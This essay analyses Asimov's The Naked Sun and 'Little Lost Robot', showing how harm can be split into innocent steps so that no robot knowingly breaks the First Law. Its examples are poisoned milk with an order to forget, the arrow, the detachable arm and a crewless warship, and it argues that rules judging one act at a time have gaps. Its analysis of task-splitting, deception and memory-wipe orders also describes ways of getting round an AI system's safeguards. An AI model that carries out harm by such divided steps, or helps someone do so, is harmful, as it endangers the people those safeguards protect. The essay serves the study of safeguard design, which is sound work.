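# Harm through divided innocent steps in Asimov's The Naked Sun

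## The poisoned drink: two innocent acts that amount to murder

Isaac Asimov's detective novel *The Naked Sun* (1957) takes place on Solaria, a planet with about twenty thousand humans and two hundred million robots. Solarians live far apart on large estates. They dislike sharing a room and talk instead by "viewing", a system of lifelike images. Elijah Baley, a policeman from Earth, has come to investigate a murder. While viewing Baley over dinner, Hannis Gruer, the planet's head of security, takes a poisoned drink and collapses. He survives but drops out of the investigation.

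The facts come out in chapter 7. No other human was on the estate. Gruer had given his robots a standing order to pour his water an hour before meals, so anyone who knew his habits could predict when a full glass would be waiting. The robot that served him knew only that it had served water.

That leaves the robots, but Solarians do not think of robots as possible poisoners. Every robot in the novel is built to follow the Three Laws of Robotics, listed here in order of priority. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing, the Second requires it to obey people, and the Third requires it to preserve itself. Anyone who takes the First Law at face value has to suppose that a human got onto Gruer's estate unnoticed. Baley decides instead that the law is weaker than people believe.

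### Baley's argument

He puts the case to Jothan Leebig, Solaria's leading roboticist, in a conversation that runs from the end of chapter 13 into chapter 14. Its steps are as follows.

1. Robots obeyed Baley when he ordered them to open his ground-car, and exposure to the open air harmed him.
2. The robots did not know that it would harm him.
3. So the First Law stops a robot only from doing what it knows to be harmful.
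4. A robot will add a liquid to a glass of milk if a man tells it that the liquid is harmless and that the milk will be thrown away.
5. A robot will serve a glass of milk if it knows of nothing wrong with the milk.
6. A robot that has obeyed an order to forget adding the liquid cannot warn anybody about it.
7. So two robots can poison a person between them without either one breaking the First Law.

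The ground-car example matters more to the argument than it may seem. Earth's people in Asimov's novel live in enclosed cities, and open sky distresses Baley badly. A Solarian robot has no reason to know this. As far as it can tell, a passenger who wants the car open wants some air. Leebig cannot reply that the robots broke the First Law, because his position is that no robot can. He has to say that the law did not apply, and only the robots' ignorance kept it from applying. A robot that understood what open spaces do to Earthmen would have had to refuse to open the car.

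The popular version of the First Law is a claim about every act of every robot, so a single injury refutes it. Distress counts as an injury: in Asimov's early story "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot treats hurt feelings as harm and tells people what they want to hear.

Baley then restates the First Law to make its condition explicit. A robot may do nothing that "to its knowledge" will harm a human being, and it may not "knowingly" let one come to harm through inaction. He accuses the roboticists of misleading the public by leaving those words out.

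This is a fair complaint about advertising but a much weaker one about engineering, because no designer could do without the condition. A robot chooses between acts by the results it expects. If it does not suspect that a drink contains poison, a built-in rule against poisoning people will not change what it does with the glass. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated Asimov's robot stories as trials of an engineering design and traced many of their plots to the fact that the robots do not know everything. In one of his examples, which involves no criminal, a robot without first-aid training moves an accident victim and breaks the person's spinal cord. The robot meant to help, and the First Law may even have driven it to act.

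The knowledge condition in Baley's restatement of the First Law also applies to Asimov's robots in other stories. Clarke pointed to another of the short stories, in which a robot with a damaged mind brushes aside a man's arm during a mock attack and breaks the bone. In the story, this does not count as a breach of the First Law, because the robot could not have known that the arm would break.

### What the second robot is for

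The ground-car example shows robots doing harm by accident. Murder requires someone to keep the robots ignorant on purpose, as in the milk example. A man tells a robot to add some liquid to a glass of milk. He says that the liquid is harmless and that the milk will be thrown away, and he orders the robot to forget the task once it has finished. Another robot, which knows none of this, serves the milk, and the person who drinks it dies.

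Each robot has taken an innocent step, meaning an act that does no harm by itself and that whoever performs it believes to be harmless. Adding the liquid to the milk hurts nobody if the milk is then poured down the drain, and serving the milk hurts nobody if nothing has been added to it. The death is a divided harm, one that several acts produce together though none of them looks harmful alone.

Baley says the man needs two robots because a single robot that both stirred in the liquid and carried the glass to the table would ask what the liquid was and whether it could hurt the person drinking it. The man is already lying about the liquid and could tell this robot that it was a sweetener, but the robot might refuse even after he assured it that the liquid was safe.

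Dividing the task between two robots can keep each robot's estimate of the risk low enough for it to obey. Suppose a robot multiplies the chance that the milk is harmful by the chance that somebody will drink it, and refuses an order if the result is above an invented limit of 1 in 1,000. The robot that adds the liquid has some doubt about an unfamiliar substance, whatever the man says, but believes the milk will be thrown away. The serving robot is sure that somebody will drink the milk but has no reason to think it harmful.

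| The robot's job | Chance that the milk is harmful | Chance that somebody drinks it | Risk as the robot sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the liquid | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Serves the milk | 1 in 1,000,000 | Certain | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Does both | 1 in 100 | Certain | 1 in 100 |

By dividing the jobs, the man has kept either robot from knowing both that the liquid may be harmful and that someone is waiting to drink it. Each robot sees a risk well under its limit and carries on, whereas a robot with both jobs would see a risk ten times over its limit and stop to ask.

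Even if the two robots pooled everything they know, they would not know that the liquid is poison, because only the man knows that. But they would know that somebody had put an unidentified liquid into the milk and that a person was about to drink it, which is enough to make a robot ask what the liquid is. Because the task is divided, neither robot has that reason to ask.

By the same arithmetic, a murderer would not need the second robot if robots believed whatever people told them about liquids. The first chance in the bottom row would shrink to almost nothing, and one robot would do both jobs without objecting. Dividing the work helps the murderer only if robots are already somewhat suspicious. Even then, the murderer must lie to the robot that adds the liquid about what will happen to the milk, or it would see the danger. Baley's example therefore combines deceit and division, and does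 not prove that division alone could defeat the First Law. Asimov's story of a falling weight raises more sharply the wider question of whether every rule that judges one act at a time has such a gap.

### The order to forget

The order to forget hides evidence of the murder, but it also keeps the robot that added the liquid from intervening. Suppose that robot keeps its memory and, a few minutes later, sees the same glass on a tray on its way to the dining room. It now knows that somebody is going to drink the milk. The First Law also forbids robots to let people come to harm through inaction, so the robot has to call out or snatch the glass away. Without the memory, it sees only a glass of milk on a tray and has no reason to act.

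This result is strange because the First Law outranks the Second, the law of obedience. But the ranking only settles conflicts that the robot can see. When the man tells the robot to forget, no harm is in prospect yet, so the robot has no reason to disobey. By the time harm is in prospect, the robot has forgotten what it would need to know to recognize it.

Clarke noticed a similar weakness in a different kind of order. In one of the stories, a human tells a robot not to move, speak or hear until somebody says its name again, and the robot sits inert. Asimov does not seem to have worked out whether the First Law still operates in that state. If it does not, Clarke observed, an attacker could neutralize a robot guard by telling it to wait. Both orders remove something the robot would need to protect a human, its attention in this case and a memory in Baley's, before any danger arises.

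Forgetting also keeps the robots from sharing what they know. Solaria's robots can communicate across the whole planet, so a robot that remembered the liquid could in principle tell the others. (The same network means the order could have come from far away, so the absence of other people on the estate clears nobody.) Forgetting also removes a witness, since a detective who questions the robot will get an honest denial. Asimov's robots can suffer a permanent mental collapse when they discover that they have unknowingly harmed someone, so a robot that remembered the milk and then heard about the death might break down, and a detective would notice a broken-down robot in the pantry.

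Leebig misses a weak point in Baley's example, which is that the order to forget is itself suspicious. A man who really wanted to see what a harmless liquid did to milk would have no reason to want the test forgotten, so a warier robot might take the order as a sign that the liquid is more likely to be dangerous. Baley's murderer needs a robot suspicious enough to question a stranger's additive at the dinner table, but not suspicious enough to wonder why it must forget the test. Nothing in the Laws rules out such a robot, but fewer robots would fit that description than the example suggests.

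Gruer's poisoning fits the scheme well. His standing order left the glass waiting for an hour, which gave another robot time to add something to it, and the robot that served him reported exactly what a robot in its position would know. But the evidence is circumstantial, and one part of it weakens another. Gruer could not be questioned, so the only witnesses to the absence of other people on the estate were his robots. If a human can make a robot forget a liquid, a human can presumably make it forget a visitor. Baley has to rely instead on Solarian manners, which make it unlikely that a Solarian would walk into another person's house. That is good evidence about Solarians in general, but it does not exclude one determined murderer.

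None of this affects Baley's argument to Leebig that two robots could have put the poison in Gruer's glass. That argument can be right even if Baley is wrong about how the poison got there.

### Leebig's replies

Leebig protests that the murderer would be the man who gave the order. This is a sensible view of guilt, and criminal law can hold a person responsible for acting through an unwitting instrument, someone or something that carries out part of a crime without knowing it. But Baley never claimed that the robots bore any malice, and Leebig has conceded his point. If the man is a murderer, there has been a murder, and the robots carried it out for him.

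The reply does limit what Baley may conclude. He has not shown that a robot can turn against people, or even that one can malfunction. Both robots in the milk example work as their makers intended, and neither breaks the First Law in its restated form. An engineer who examined them would find no fault to repair.

Leebig then says that no man would give such an order. This also concedes the point, since he would need to deny that anyone would do it only if someone could. Baley answers that a man has already done it, and that Gruer is the proof. Strictly, this is circular, because Baley uses the poisoning as evidence that people give such orders and uses the order to explain the poisoning. He does not need the circular argument. Whatever the method, someone poisoned Gruer, so at least one person on or around Solaria was willing to kill, and it is unreasonable to suppose that this person would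 refuse to lie to a robot. The exchange also reads differently after chapter 17, in which Baley accuses Leebig himself.

Leebig is more convincing when he says that the orders would have to be very clever. Giving orders to Asimov's robots is hard even for people who mean well. Clarke recalled a story in which a human tells a robot to pull a bar towards it "firmly", and the robot, which is far stronger than a man, bends the bar and ruins an experiment. A poisoner must know the household's routine, guess what would make each robot hesitate, and give each one a story that leaves no questions open. Few people could do this reliably, and if the murderer got the wording wrong, a robot would ask about the order in front of the intended victim.

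Still, the reply concerns how often such murders would happen, not whether they can. The example also weakens the reply, since Baley is a policeman with no training in robotics and his order takes only a few plain sentences. If the orders do demand rare skill, that narrows the list of suspects to people who understand robots very well, and Leebig would be near the top of it.

His remaining reply is that robots can be made more foolproof. This is a promise about future robots, and by making it he admits that the present ones can be tricked this way. How much it would help depends on what the makers would change. One option is to make the robots more cautious. In the invented figures, a robot that balked at a risk of 1 in 20,000 would refuse to add the liquid to the milk, and the plot would fail at the start. But it would also refuse harmless orders, such as an honest cook's request to try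 a few drops from an unlabelled bottle in a sauce that nobody was going to eat.

Clarke pointed out that in many of Asimov's stories a robot can hardly do anything without some risk to a human being, so a useful robot has to judge how much risk to accept. In the first of these stories, "Robbie", the robot snatches up a little girl at full speed to save her from a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. A robot that would not accept even that much harm would have let the tractor hit her.

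The makers might instead build robots that refuse to forget, or that tell one another about unusual orders. These changes address the source of the problem, because they let a robot connect the doubtful liquid with the person about to drink it. The robot would then no longer judge only its own act, which is a bigger concession than Leebig appears to notice. When Baley presses him for an expert opinion, he admits that two robots could carry out the poisoning.

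### The knowledge condition outside the novel

Writers who treat the Laws as engineering mostly accept Baley's restatement, but they have not always considered its consequences. Clarke, for example, took both views in one article. In the first part, he held that the First Law prevents anyone from using a robot as a "tool or accomplice" in murder. In the second, published a month later, he wrote that people can still die through the actions of robots even if no single robot can harm a human, and he used the milk case as an example.

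The two statements are consistent if "accomplice" and "tool" mean different things. The First Law does rule out a robot accomplice, which would know the plan, but it doesn't stop a robot from being used as a tool without knowing the plan. Clarke also describes the milk case as a death that happens in one of the stories. In *The Naked Sun*, Baley only poses it to Leebig as a hypothetical, and the man who is actually poisoned drinks water and survives. The mistake doesn't affect Clarke's point, but it makes the fictional evidence look a little stronger than it is.

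Clarke drew a more useful conclusion from the case, arguing that the Laws have to be part of a system that also gathers information and weighs decisions, because a robot that perceives or understands too little will do harm under any law. He also noticed that the Laws govern dealings between robots and humans, and so suit a world in which each robot works more or less by itself. They contain almost nothing about large numbers of robots working together, and Solaria has ten thousand robots for every person.

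The additional laws that Clarke proposed for this problem deal mainly with rank. A robot would have to obey and protect the robots set over it, for instance. This probably would not have helped Gruer. Even if the robot that tampered with the glass and the robot that served it answered to the same overseer, the overseer would catch the plot only if it heard about both jobs and compared them, which a chain of command allows but does not require.

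Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes the same lesson from the novel, that a criminal can divide a violation among several robots so that none of them knows it is taking part. The book lists this alongside other ways a robot may break the Laws unknowingly, such as having the wrong definition of a human being or not being aware that it is a robot. All of these are failures of information, but they need different repairs. An engineer could in principle find a wrong definition of "human" by examining the robot that has it, but examining the robot that served the milk would reveal only an ordinary belief that the milk was fine.

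To deal with the ambiguities of the Laws, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* considers replacing them with numbers. The designers assign a value to each possible outcome. The machine estimates the probability of each outcome under each possible action and takes the action with the highest expected value. This helps with some of Asimov's puzzles. A robot that sees one person about to attack another cannot obey a flat ban on both harming people and letting them be harmed, but it can choose the less bad outcome. The method does not help with the milk, because the probabilities still depend on what the machine knows. If such a robot were told that the liquid was harmless and the milk was going to be thrown away, it would multiply the same two small chances and add the liquid.

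## The arrow, the detachable arm and the crewless warship

Gruer's drink is one of three attacks in the novel, and Baley eventually blames Leebig for all of them. Before Baley reaches Solaria, someone kills Rikaine Delmarre, who ran the center where the planet grows and raises its children, by beating him over the head in his own house. The only other person there was his wife, Gladia, who says she remembers nothing, and nobody could find the weapon. In chapter 12, a poisoned arrow narrowly misses Baley while he is visiting Delmarre's center, known as the farm.

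The motive for all three is Leebig's secret work on a warship with a robot brain and no crew, which could kill people in spite of the First Law. Delmarre opposed him, Gruer was investigating, and Baley had come to find out who killed Delmarre.

Milicia (2019), in *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun by Isaac Asimov*, describes Leebig as tricking robots into becoming agents of crime. That is true of each of these plots, but the tricks differ in kind, and only the arrow repeats the two-robot method that Baley explains with the glass of milk.

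| Plot | Who takes the last step | What is hidden, and from whom | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arrow | A boy, who shoots at Baley | The poison, from the boy and from the robot that gives him the arrow; the target, from the robot that poisons it | The boy, by not shooting; the two robots, by comparing what they knew |
| The arm | Gladia, who hits her husband | What Gladia will do, from the robot; Leebig's plan, from Gladia | Gladia, by not striking; the robot, by keeping its arm |
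| The warship | The ship, which fires | The people aboard the other ship, from the warship | The warship, by checking for people first |

### The boy with the bow

Leebig used two robots for the arrow. One poisoned it, and the other gave it to a boy named Bik and told him that the visitor was an Earthman. Solarians think of Earth people as dirty and diseased, and Bik shot at the visitor.

The robots' jobs match those in the milk example. If the two robots had shared what they knew, they would have realized that a child was carrying a poisoned arrow, and the First Law would have required them to go after him.

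This suggests a test for whether a plot depends on dividing the steps. A plot passes if the danger would become obvious once everyone who took part, apart from the person behind it, pooled what they knew. Such a plot worked partly because each of them knew only a piece. The milk and the arrow both pass this test.

The arrow adds a human being at the end of the chain. In Gruer's case a robot has to bring the glass, so the last step has to look as harmless as serving water. The First Law does not bind Bik, so he can shoot at a man on purpose. A child with a bow will usually miss or leave only a scratch, but poison on the tip makes a scratch enough to kill.

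Bik's shot is therefore not quite innocent. He does not know the arrow is deadly, but he knows he is shooting at somebody, even if he only wants to scare him. Criminal law has ways of dealing with people who act through a child or a deceived adult. The robots pose a more basic difficulty, because neither does anything it would recognize as part of an attack.

The robot that gave Bik the arrow is the weak point in the plan. A robot serving milk has no reason to expect trouble, but this one armed a boy and told him that a man he had learned to despise was nearby. To miss the danger, it would have needed to know very little about boys. Perhaps it thought of archery as a game and of the news as a warning. A robot that believes a visitor may carry an infection has a First Law reason to warn a child to keep away. If Leebig presented the order as a health precaution, the robot's concern for Bik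 would have helped to get Baley shot at.

### A weapon in the middle of a quarrel

Nobody found the weapon that killed Delmarre because it was part of a robot. In Baley's reconstruction, Leebig instructed one of the household robots to detach its arm and give it to Gladia at the height of a quarrel with her husband. She hit him with it and killed him, then fell into a kind of trance and later had no memory of what she had done.

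Pooling what the participants knew would not have helped Delmarre. No second robot knew a fact that the first one lacked, and nobody had disguised the arm or its weight. The robot could see that Gladia was furious, and she could see what she was holding. Neither knew that Leebig had planned the moment, but Gladia did not need to know that to put the arm down.

The robot failed to foresee what an angry person might do with a metal arm. This would be hard to believe on Earth, but Solarians avoid being in the same room, so a Solarian robot has few chances to learn what people do to each other at close quarters. It knew as little about violence as the robots that opened Baley's ground-car knew about Earthmen.

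Leebig's order was odd. A robot told to hand over its arm while two people are shouting at each other has reason to ask what the arm is for, and Leebig would have needed a good answer ready. The First Law also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so the robot should have tried to block the blow once Gladia raised the arm, though it had perhaps a second to do so and only one arm left.

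Leebig's plan looks unreliable because he could not know that Gladia would strike, but he could try again with little risk if she didn't. If she had dropped the arm or stared at it, the robot could have put it back on and waited for the next quarrel, and nobody would have had reason to suspect a murder attempt. A failed poisoning, by contrast, would have left a sick man and a glass to examine.

The evidence for this account is thin. Gladia remembers nothing, and the robot was in no state to testify. She might have shouted at the robot to give her its arm without Leebig having been involved at all. The First Law counts against this, because a robot that gets such an order from an enraged woman with her husband standing in front of her has strong reason to refuse. It would be more likely to obey if a trusted roboticist had already given it an instruction and explained why. Leebig's involvement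 makes the robot's behavior easier to understand, but nobody in the novel can use the robot to prove it.

How much of the guilt belongs to Gladia is harder to settle. She did not know about the plot, but she knew she was striking the blow. Baley covers up her part because he believes the Solarian way of life had driven her to a breakdown, and she leaves for another planet, Aurora. This is generous, since handing a knife to an angry man is terrible, but we usually still hold the man partly responsible if he uses it. In her favor, Leebig chose the moment because he expected her to lose control of herself, and her collapse afterwards suggests that he was right. Her loss of memory also protected Leebig, much as an order to forget protects the man in the milk example, although Leebig could not have ordered it.

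### The ship that expects no crew

Leebig's warship has its own robot brain and carries no people, so it would need nobody else's help to attack. It would assume that every other ship is empty too. It could then fire on a ship full of people without breaking the First Law as Baley restates it, because it would not knowingly be harming anyone.

The warship plot relies on deceit alone. One machine performs the whole act, and a single false belief makes the act look harmless. Baley's milk example combined deceit with division and left open how much each contributed. The warship would be far more destructive than any of Leebig's other schemes because the same deception could work throughout a war, whereas a poisoner has to prepare a new trick for each victim.

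It is less clear why the ship would go on believing it. The robot in the milk example kept some doubt about a stranger's liquid, whatever the stranger told it, and the stakes are much higher in a battle. Suppose the warship estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that an enemy ship has people aboard. That is well under the invented limit of 1 in 1,000 from the milk example. But an enemy ship might carry 500 people, and a robot that counted lives would expect one death for every 20 ships it destroyed. To keep expected deaths to one per 1,000 ships, the chance of a crew would have to be no more than 1 in 500,000.

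Leebig therefore needs a robot that is close to certain, and building the brain into the ship helps. When a man tells a household robot that a liquid is safe, the robot can doubt him. The warship would have no such occasion for doubt, because the only ship it knows well is itself. It has no crew, so it would assume that crewless ships are normal.

Keeping the warship ignorant would be much harder than keeping a secret from a robot in a pantry. A single radio message from a human captain could raise its estimate of the chance that humans are aboard above 1 in 500,000. The enemy could also broadcast recorded voices from empty ships, and a cautious warship would have to hold its fire against those too. Leebig would have to make the warship ignore most transmissions from other ships, or teach it that all such voices are tricks. Baley is right that the First Law as he restates it would permit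 the warship, but he does not show that the warship would be a dependable weapon.

Asimov returned to Solaria in a later novel, *Robots and Empire* (1985), with a different way around the First Law. By then the Solarians have vanished and left their robots behind. According to Fandom's plot summary, an overseer robot attacks a visitor, D.G. Baley, who is a descendant of Elijah. R. Daneel Olivaw, the humanoid robot who was Elijah's partner on the murder case, explains that the overseer's definition of a human being had been modified to include only people who spoke with a Solarian accent. Gladia, who has come back with the visitors, still has the accent, but D.G. does not.

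The warship knows what a human being is but is mistaken about where the humans are. The overseer can see D.G. in front of her but does not recognize him as human, so evidence that would stop the warship would not stop her. If D.G. had pleaded for his life, his accent would have confirmed her belief that he was not human.

An engineer could examine the overseer and find her wrong definition, or examine the warship, find its assumption and compare it with the ships at any spaceport. But in both cases, the only people with access to the brain are those who put the error there.

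The narrow definition of a human being also endangers the Solarians themselves. According to Fandom, D.G. points out that a Solarian whose accent slipped for a moment might be attacked, and the visitors take this as a sign that the Solarians really have left. Similarly, the warship would not spare a Solarian crew unless it had instructions about which ships to leave alone. The accent test would also give an enemy who learned to speak like a Solarian the protection that D.G. was refused.

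### The limp and the lisp

The robots' own injuries gave Baley a clue to how Delmarre died. The poisoning left the robot that served Gruer with a limp and a lisp, while the robot at Delmarre's death was ruined. Asimov's robots can break down over harm they failed to prevent as well as harm they helped cause, but the difference between the two robots suggests that the ruined one had played the larger part. Giving up its own arm and then seeing somebody beat a man to death with it is much worse for a robot than serving a glass of water that turns out to contain poison.

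The comparison is suggestive, but it is weak evidence by itself. The whole difference might be due to Gruer surviving and Delmarre dying. A robot that had only watched the killing from across the room, and had reached Delmarre too late, might also have broken down. The missing weapon strengthens the clue, because the detachable arm explains both the missing weapon and the breakdown, while a robot that only watched explains just the breakdown.

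The damage also shows that the First Law's effect on a robot depends on what it believes before it acts and what it learns afterwards. The robot that served Gruer suffered for its act once it had watched him collapse, though the same law had allowed that act a few minutes earlier.

This is nearly useless as a safeguard, because it comes too late for the victim and affects the wrong robot. In the milk example, the order to forget would spare the robot that added the liquid, while the robot that carried the glass in good faith would be left with a limp. A detective looking for damaged robots would find the last one in the chain, which knew the least about the plot. At the farm he would find no damaged robots, because the arrow missed and there was no injury for them to discover.

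Discovering the truth would do the most damage in the warship's case, because Leebig would want the ship to fight again. A poisoner has to keep a robot ignorant only until the victim drinks, since the murder succeeds even if the robot breaks down later. If the warship searched the wreckage after its first battle and found bodies, it might be as useless afterwards as the robot in Delmarre's house. Leebig would therefore have to hide from it both the people it attacked and the bodies left afterwards.

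### Baley's own orders

Baley also gets robots to do things for him that they might refuse if they knew more. Daneel understands what open sky does to an Earthman, so the First Law obliges him to keep Baley indoors. As Milicia recounts, Baley has to escape from him to investigate in person. He does this in chapter 9, where the household robots have taken Daneel for a human being. Baley truthfully tells them that Daneel is a robot and orders them to keep him where he is.

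Baley's orders to hold Daneel prisoner turn out to have loopholes, which lends some support to Leebig's later point about how clever a murderer's orders would have to be. But Daneel was looking for loopholes. A robot that thinks it is testing a harmless liquid has no reason to look for them, so a poisoner's orders can be less strict than Baley's.

The household robots also had a First Law problem they did not know about. By holding Daneel, they were letting Baley go out under the open sky, which would harm him. Daneel could have explained this, and if the robots believed him, they would have had to release him. So a secure order would have had to tell them to ignore anything Daneel said about Baley's safety, which is close to the kind of order Leebig gave. Baley meant no harm to anybody except perhaps himself, and he had good reasons to leave the house, but he relied on the robots not knowing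 what the outing would do to him.

The outing takes Baley to the farm, where he is outdoors without his bodyguard when Bik shoots at him. Daneel would probably have kept Baley from going there. The robots that held Daneel in the house thus helped make the attack possible, though Leebig had not arranged for them to hold him and they knew nothing about an arrow.

Leebig's own death follows the same pattern. In chapter 17 Baley accuses him in front of the other Solarians, all of them viewing from their own estates, and sends Daneel to his house to arrest him. Even for a Solarian, Leebig has an extreme fear of being in the same room as another person. He doesn't know that Daneel is a robot, and he kills himself rather than face him. Daneel has caused a death by walking into a house, and Baley says that he did not foresee it.

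Baley's defense is believable about the suicide but weaker about the distress. He and Daneel both knew that Solarians dread company, and Baley had already seen how badly Leebig took the idea of a visitor. If hurt feelings count as harm, as they do in "Liar!", then a robot that knew it would terrify Leebig had a First Law reason to stay outside, or at least to call out that it was a robot. Daneel may have judged that the danger from Leebig's warships outweighed one man's terror. That would be a sound reason for the arrest, but it would not explain why Leebig had to think a human was making it.

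Judging by the robot with the limp, the discovery should have done Daneel some damage, yet he still works well in the later novels. Perhaps a robot is damaged less when the dead man chose to die, or when it had a strong reason for what it did. If so, the damage depends on more than the robot's place in the chain of events, and the ruined robot in Delmarre's house is a little harder to interpret.

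Leebig's death differs from his own plots in that nobody intended it. Daneel did not know how Leebig would react, and Leebig did not know that Daneel was a robot. Baley knew both that Daneel was a robot and that Leebig was terrified of human visitors. He had told a few household robots the truth about Daneel in chapter 9 to get out of the house, and telling Leebig the same thing in chapter 17 would probably have saved Leebig's life.

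## The falling weight: what a rule that judges one act at a time cannot see

"Little Lost Robot" (1947), reprinted in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), takes place on Hyper Base, a research station where physicists work close to gamma radiation. A man can safely spend half an hour in one of the weaker fields, but the radiation can destroy a robot's brain. The robots kept going in anyway to drag the men out. When the physicists explained that nobody was in danger, the robots replied that a man might forget the time and stay an hour. Ordering the robots to keep out also failed, because the First Law outranks obedience.

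The government therefore had the manufacturer build a few robots whose First Law reads only "No robot may harm a human being", without the clause about letting people come to harm through inaction. One of these robots, Nestor 10, disappears after an irritated physicist tells it to go lose itself. It hides among sixty-two ordinary robots of the same model.

Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, would rather destroy all sixty-three robots than let the modified one escape. Her colleague Peter Bogert thinks the modified robots are harmless and challenges her to name one way such a robot could hurt anybody. She answers that it could drop a heavy weight on a man. If the robot knows it is strong and quick enough to snatch the weight away in time, letting go does not break its law. Once it has let go, the robot can change its mind and do nothing while gravity brings the weight down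 on the man.

### The drop, moment by moment

| Moment | What the robot knows | Modified First Law | Full First Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds the weight over the man | The man is safe while it keeps its grip | Allows this | Allows this |
| It lets go | It can still catch the weight | Allows this | Allows this, if the robot is sure of the catch |
| The weight is falling, within reach | The man will be hurt unless it moves | Allows it to stand still | Requires it to catch the weight |
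| The weight is out of reach | It can no longer help | Demands nothing | Demands nothing the robot can still do |

Calvin's argument depends on what the robot expects to do after it lets go of the weight. If it has already decided not to catch the weight, it knows that letting go will injure the man, so even the modified law forbids it to let go. This is why she has the robot change its mind while the weight is in the air. On that reading, the robot could kill someone, but it could hardly plan the killing before letting go.

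Her wording also allows a more worrying reading. She talks about the robot's strength and reaction speed, which show that it could prevent the injury but not that it will. If the law requires only that the robot be able to prevent the injury, a resentful robot could plan the murder from the start.

Nobody in the story dies this way, but Calvin uses the idea to design a test. A weight drops towards a seated man, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment while all sixty-three robots watch.

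Restoring the missing clause closes the gap. While the weight is falling, the robot can see the man and the weight and knows it can reach them. It does not have to remember letting go, because it would have the same duty if somebody else had dropped the weight.

The clause does not protect the person who drinks the milk in Baley's example, because the robots handling the milk have the rule but don't know enough to apply it. They differ from the robot with the weight, which knows everything that matters but has no rule that would make it act.

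### A general result

Any rule that judges each act separately is limited in what it can do, even if it is better than the First Law.

A single-act rule permits or forbids each act without regard to earlier or later acts. If every act in a harmful series also occurs in some harmless series, where it looks the same to whoever applies the rule, then a single-act rule must either permit the whole harmful series or forbid some harmless acts.

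The rule's verdict depends only on the act, so it is the same wherever the act occurs. If the rule permits every act in the harmful series, somebody can carry out the whole series. If it forbids at least one of them, it also forbids that act in the harmless series where it occurs.

The proof doesn't require anyone to lie. Dividing a harmful plan into steps is enough to defeat a rule that judges one act at a time, provided that each step looks the same as a harmless one. In the milk example, the first step meets that condition because the lie makes a poisoner's order look like an honest request to try something out on waste milk.

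The condition also explains why some single-act rules work well. People almost never have a harmless reason to stand still while a weight falls on a man within their reach, so a rule against it rarely forbids anything harmless. Calvin's own test is a rare exception because the force beam would have saved the man anyway. A designer can also sometimes escape the result by having the robot examine each act more closely. If poison smelled of almonds and flavoring never did, a robot that could detect the smell could tell the two acts apart, refusing the poison and adding the flavoring.

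Hyper Base had already run into the other half of the result before anyone thought about falling weights. A man who steps into a gamma field for ten minutes begins exactly like a man who will forget the time and stay for an hour, and they differ only in what they do later. The robots had to decide when he stepped in, so they pulled out men who were safe. Each of these rescues was a needless refusal, meaning it blocked an act that would have done no harm. The manufacturer ended the needless refusals by removing the clause, but this made the falling weight possible.

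A less drastic repair would have been to give the robots a clock. A robot that noted when each man went in and fetched him after twenty-five minutes would have left most of the work undisturbed, and it would no longer have judged each moment by itself. This would have worked only in the weaker fields, because the radiation in the stronger ones would destroy the robot before it reached the man.

### A thousand glasses of milk

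How well a single-act rule works depends on how often each step occurs harmlessly. In an invented example, people order robots to add a liquid to a glass of milk 1,000 times. The robots pour 995 of these glasses down the drain and serve the other five. Four of the five are flavored drinks, and one is used to commit murder. Over the same period, robots serve 10,000 glasses of milk in total, including these five.

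| Rule | Effect on the murder | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | Does not stop it | 0 |
| Refuse every order to add a liquid | Stops it | 999 |
| Refuse half of those orders at random | Stops it half the time | About 500 |
| Refuse to serve any milk | Stops it | 9,999 |
| Refuse to serve milk that a robot has altered | Stops it | 4 |

Only the last rule takes two acts into account. To follow it, a robot must know that a glass is about to reach somebody and that a robot added something to it earlier. Under the other rules, robots either let the murder happen or refuse hundreds of harmless orders to prevent it. Refusing at random halves the number of harmless orders refused, but also halves the chance of preventing the murder.

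The record makes a murder easier to detect, even if no one learns what the liquid is. Of all the orders to add a liquid, 1 in 1,000 leads to a murder, which is exactly the invented limit that the robots used earlier. A robot that refused only risks above that limit would carry out all of these orders, even if it knew the true figures. Of the altered glasses on their way to a drinker, 1 in 5 leads to a murder, which is 200 times the limit.

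The record does well in this example because robots in the invented household serve so few of the altered glasses. If people there often flavored their milk, and robots served 500 of the 1,000 altered glasses, stopping those 500 would mean 499 needless refusals. That is still fewer than 999, but it would be a burden on the cook. A record helps most when the combination of acts is rare in ordinary life, however common each act is by itself.

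### Why the radio link did not help

The robot with the tray can stop the altered milk from being served only if it learns that the milk was altered. The robot that added the liquid could have told it by radio before obeying the order to forget.

Computer scientists call what these two robots had between them distributed knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, studied groups of computers that each have only part of the information. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact, even if no member does.

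The pooling test for Leebig's plots was much the same, a check on whether the participants had distributed knowledge of the danger. In the milk example, the two robots have this knowledge just after the liquid goes in, if the serving robot already has its orders.

A radio link lets robots pool what they know but gives them no reason to do it. Halpern and Moses call it "fact discovery" when a fact goes from being distributed in a group to being known by at least one member. One of their examples is deadlock, in which several computers halt because each is waiting for another. Waiting is normal, so no computer has cause to report it, and a separate procedure has to collect the information and detect the circle. Adding liquid to waste milk and carrying a glass to a table are just as ordinary. Each robot would have to know about the other's task to realize that its own was worth reporting.

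Solaria's two hundred million robots are in radio contact, but they have separate memories, which is why a man can order one of them to forget something without affecting the rest. If they shared a single memory, they would come close to being one huge mind. According to Halpern and Moses, when processors base all their knowledge on a common memory, each one already knows whatever the group could work out. This no longer holds when each processor has its own memory and a network connects them, as with Solaria's robots.

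The order to forget does more damage than keeping the robots out of touch would. If the radio failed, the two robots would still hold distributed knowledge of the danger, and a detective could work it out by questioning both. Once the first robot has forgotten the liquid, neither robot knows about it, so nobody can work out the danger from what they know. Asking every robot in the house about the glass just before dinner would therefore be too late. The first robot has to report the liquid when it adds it, and somebody else has to keep the report.

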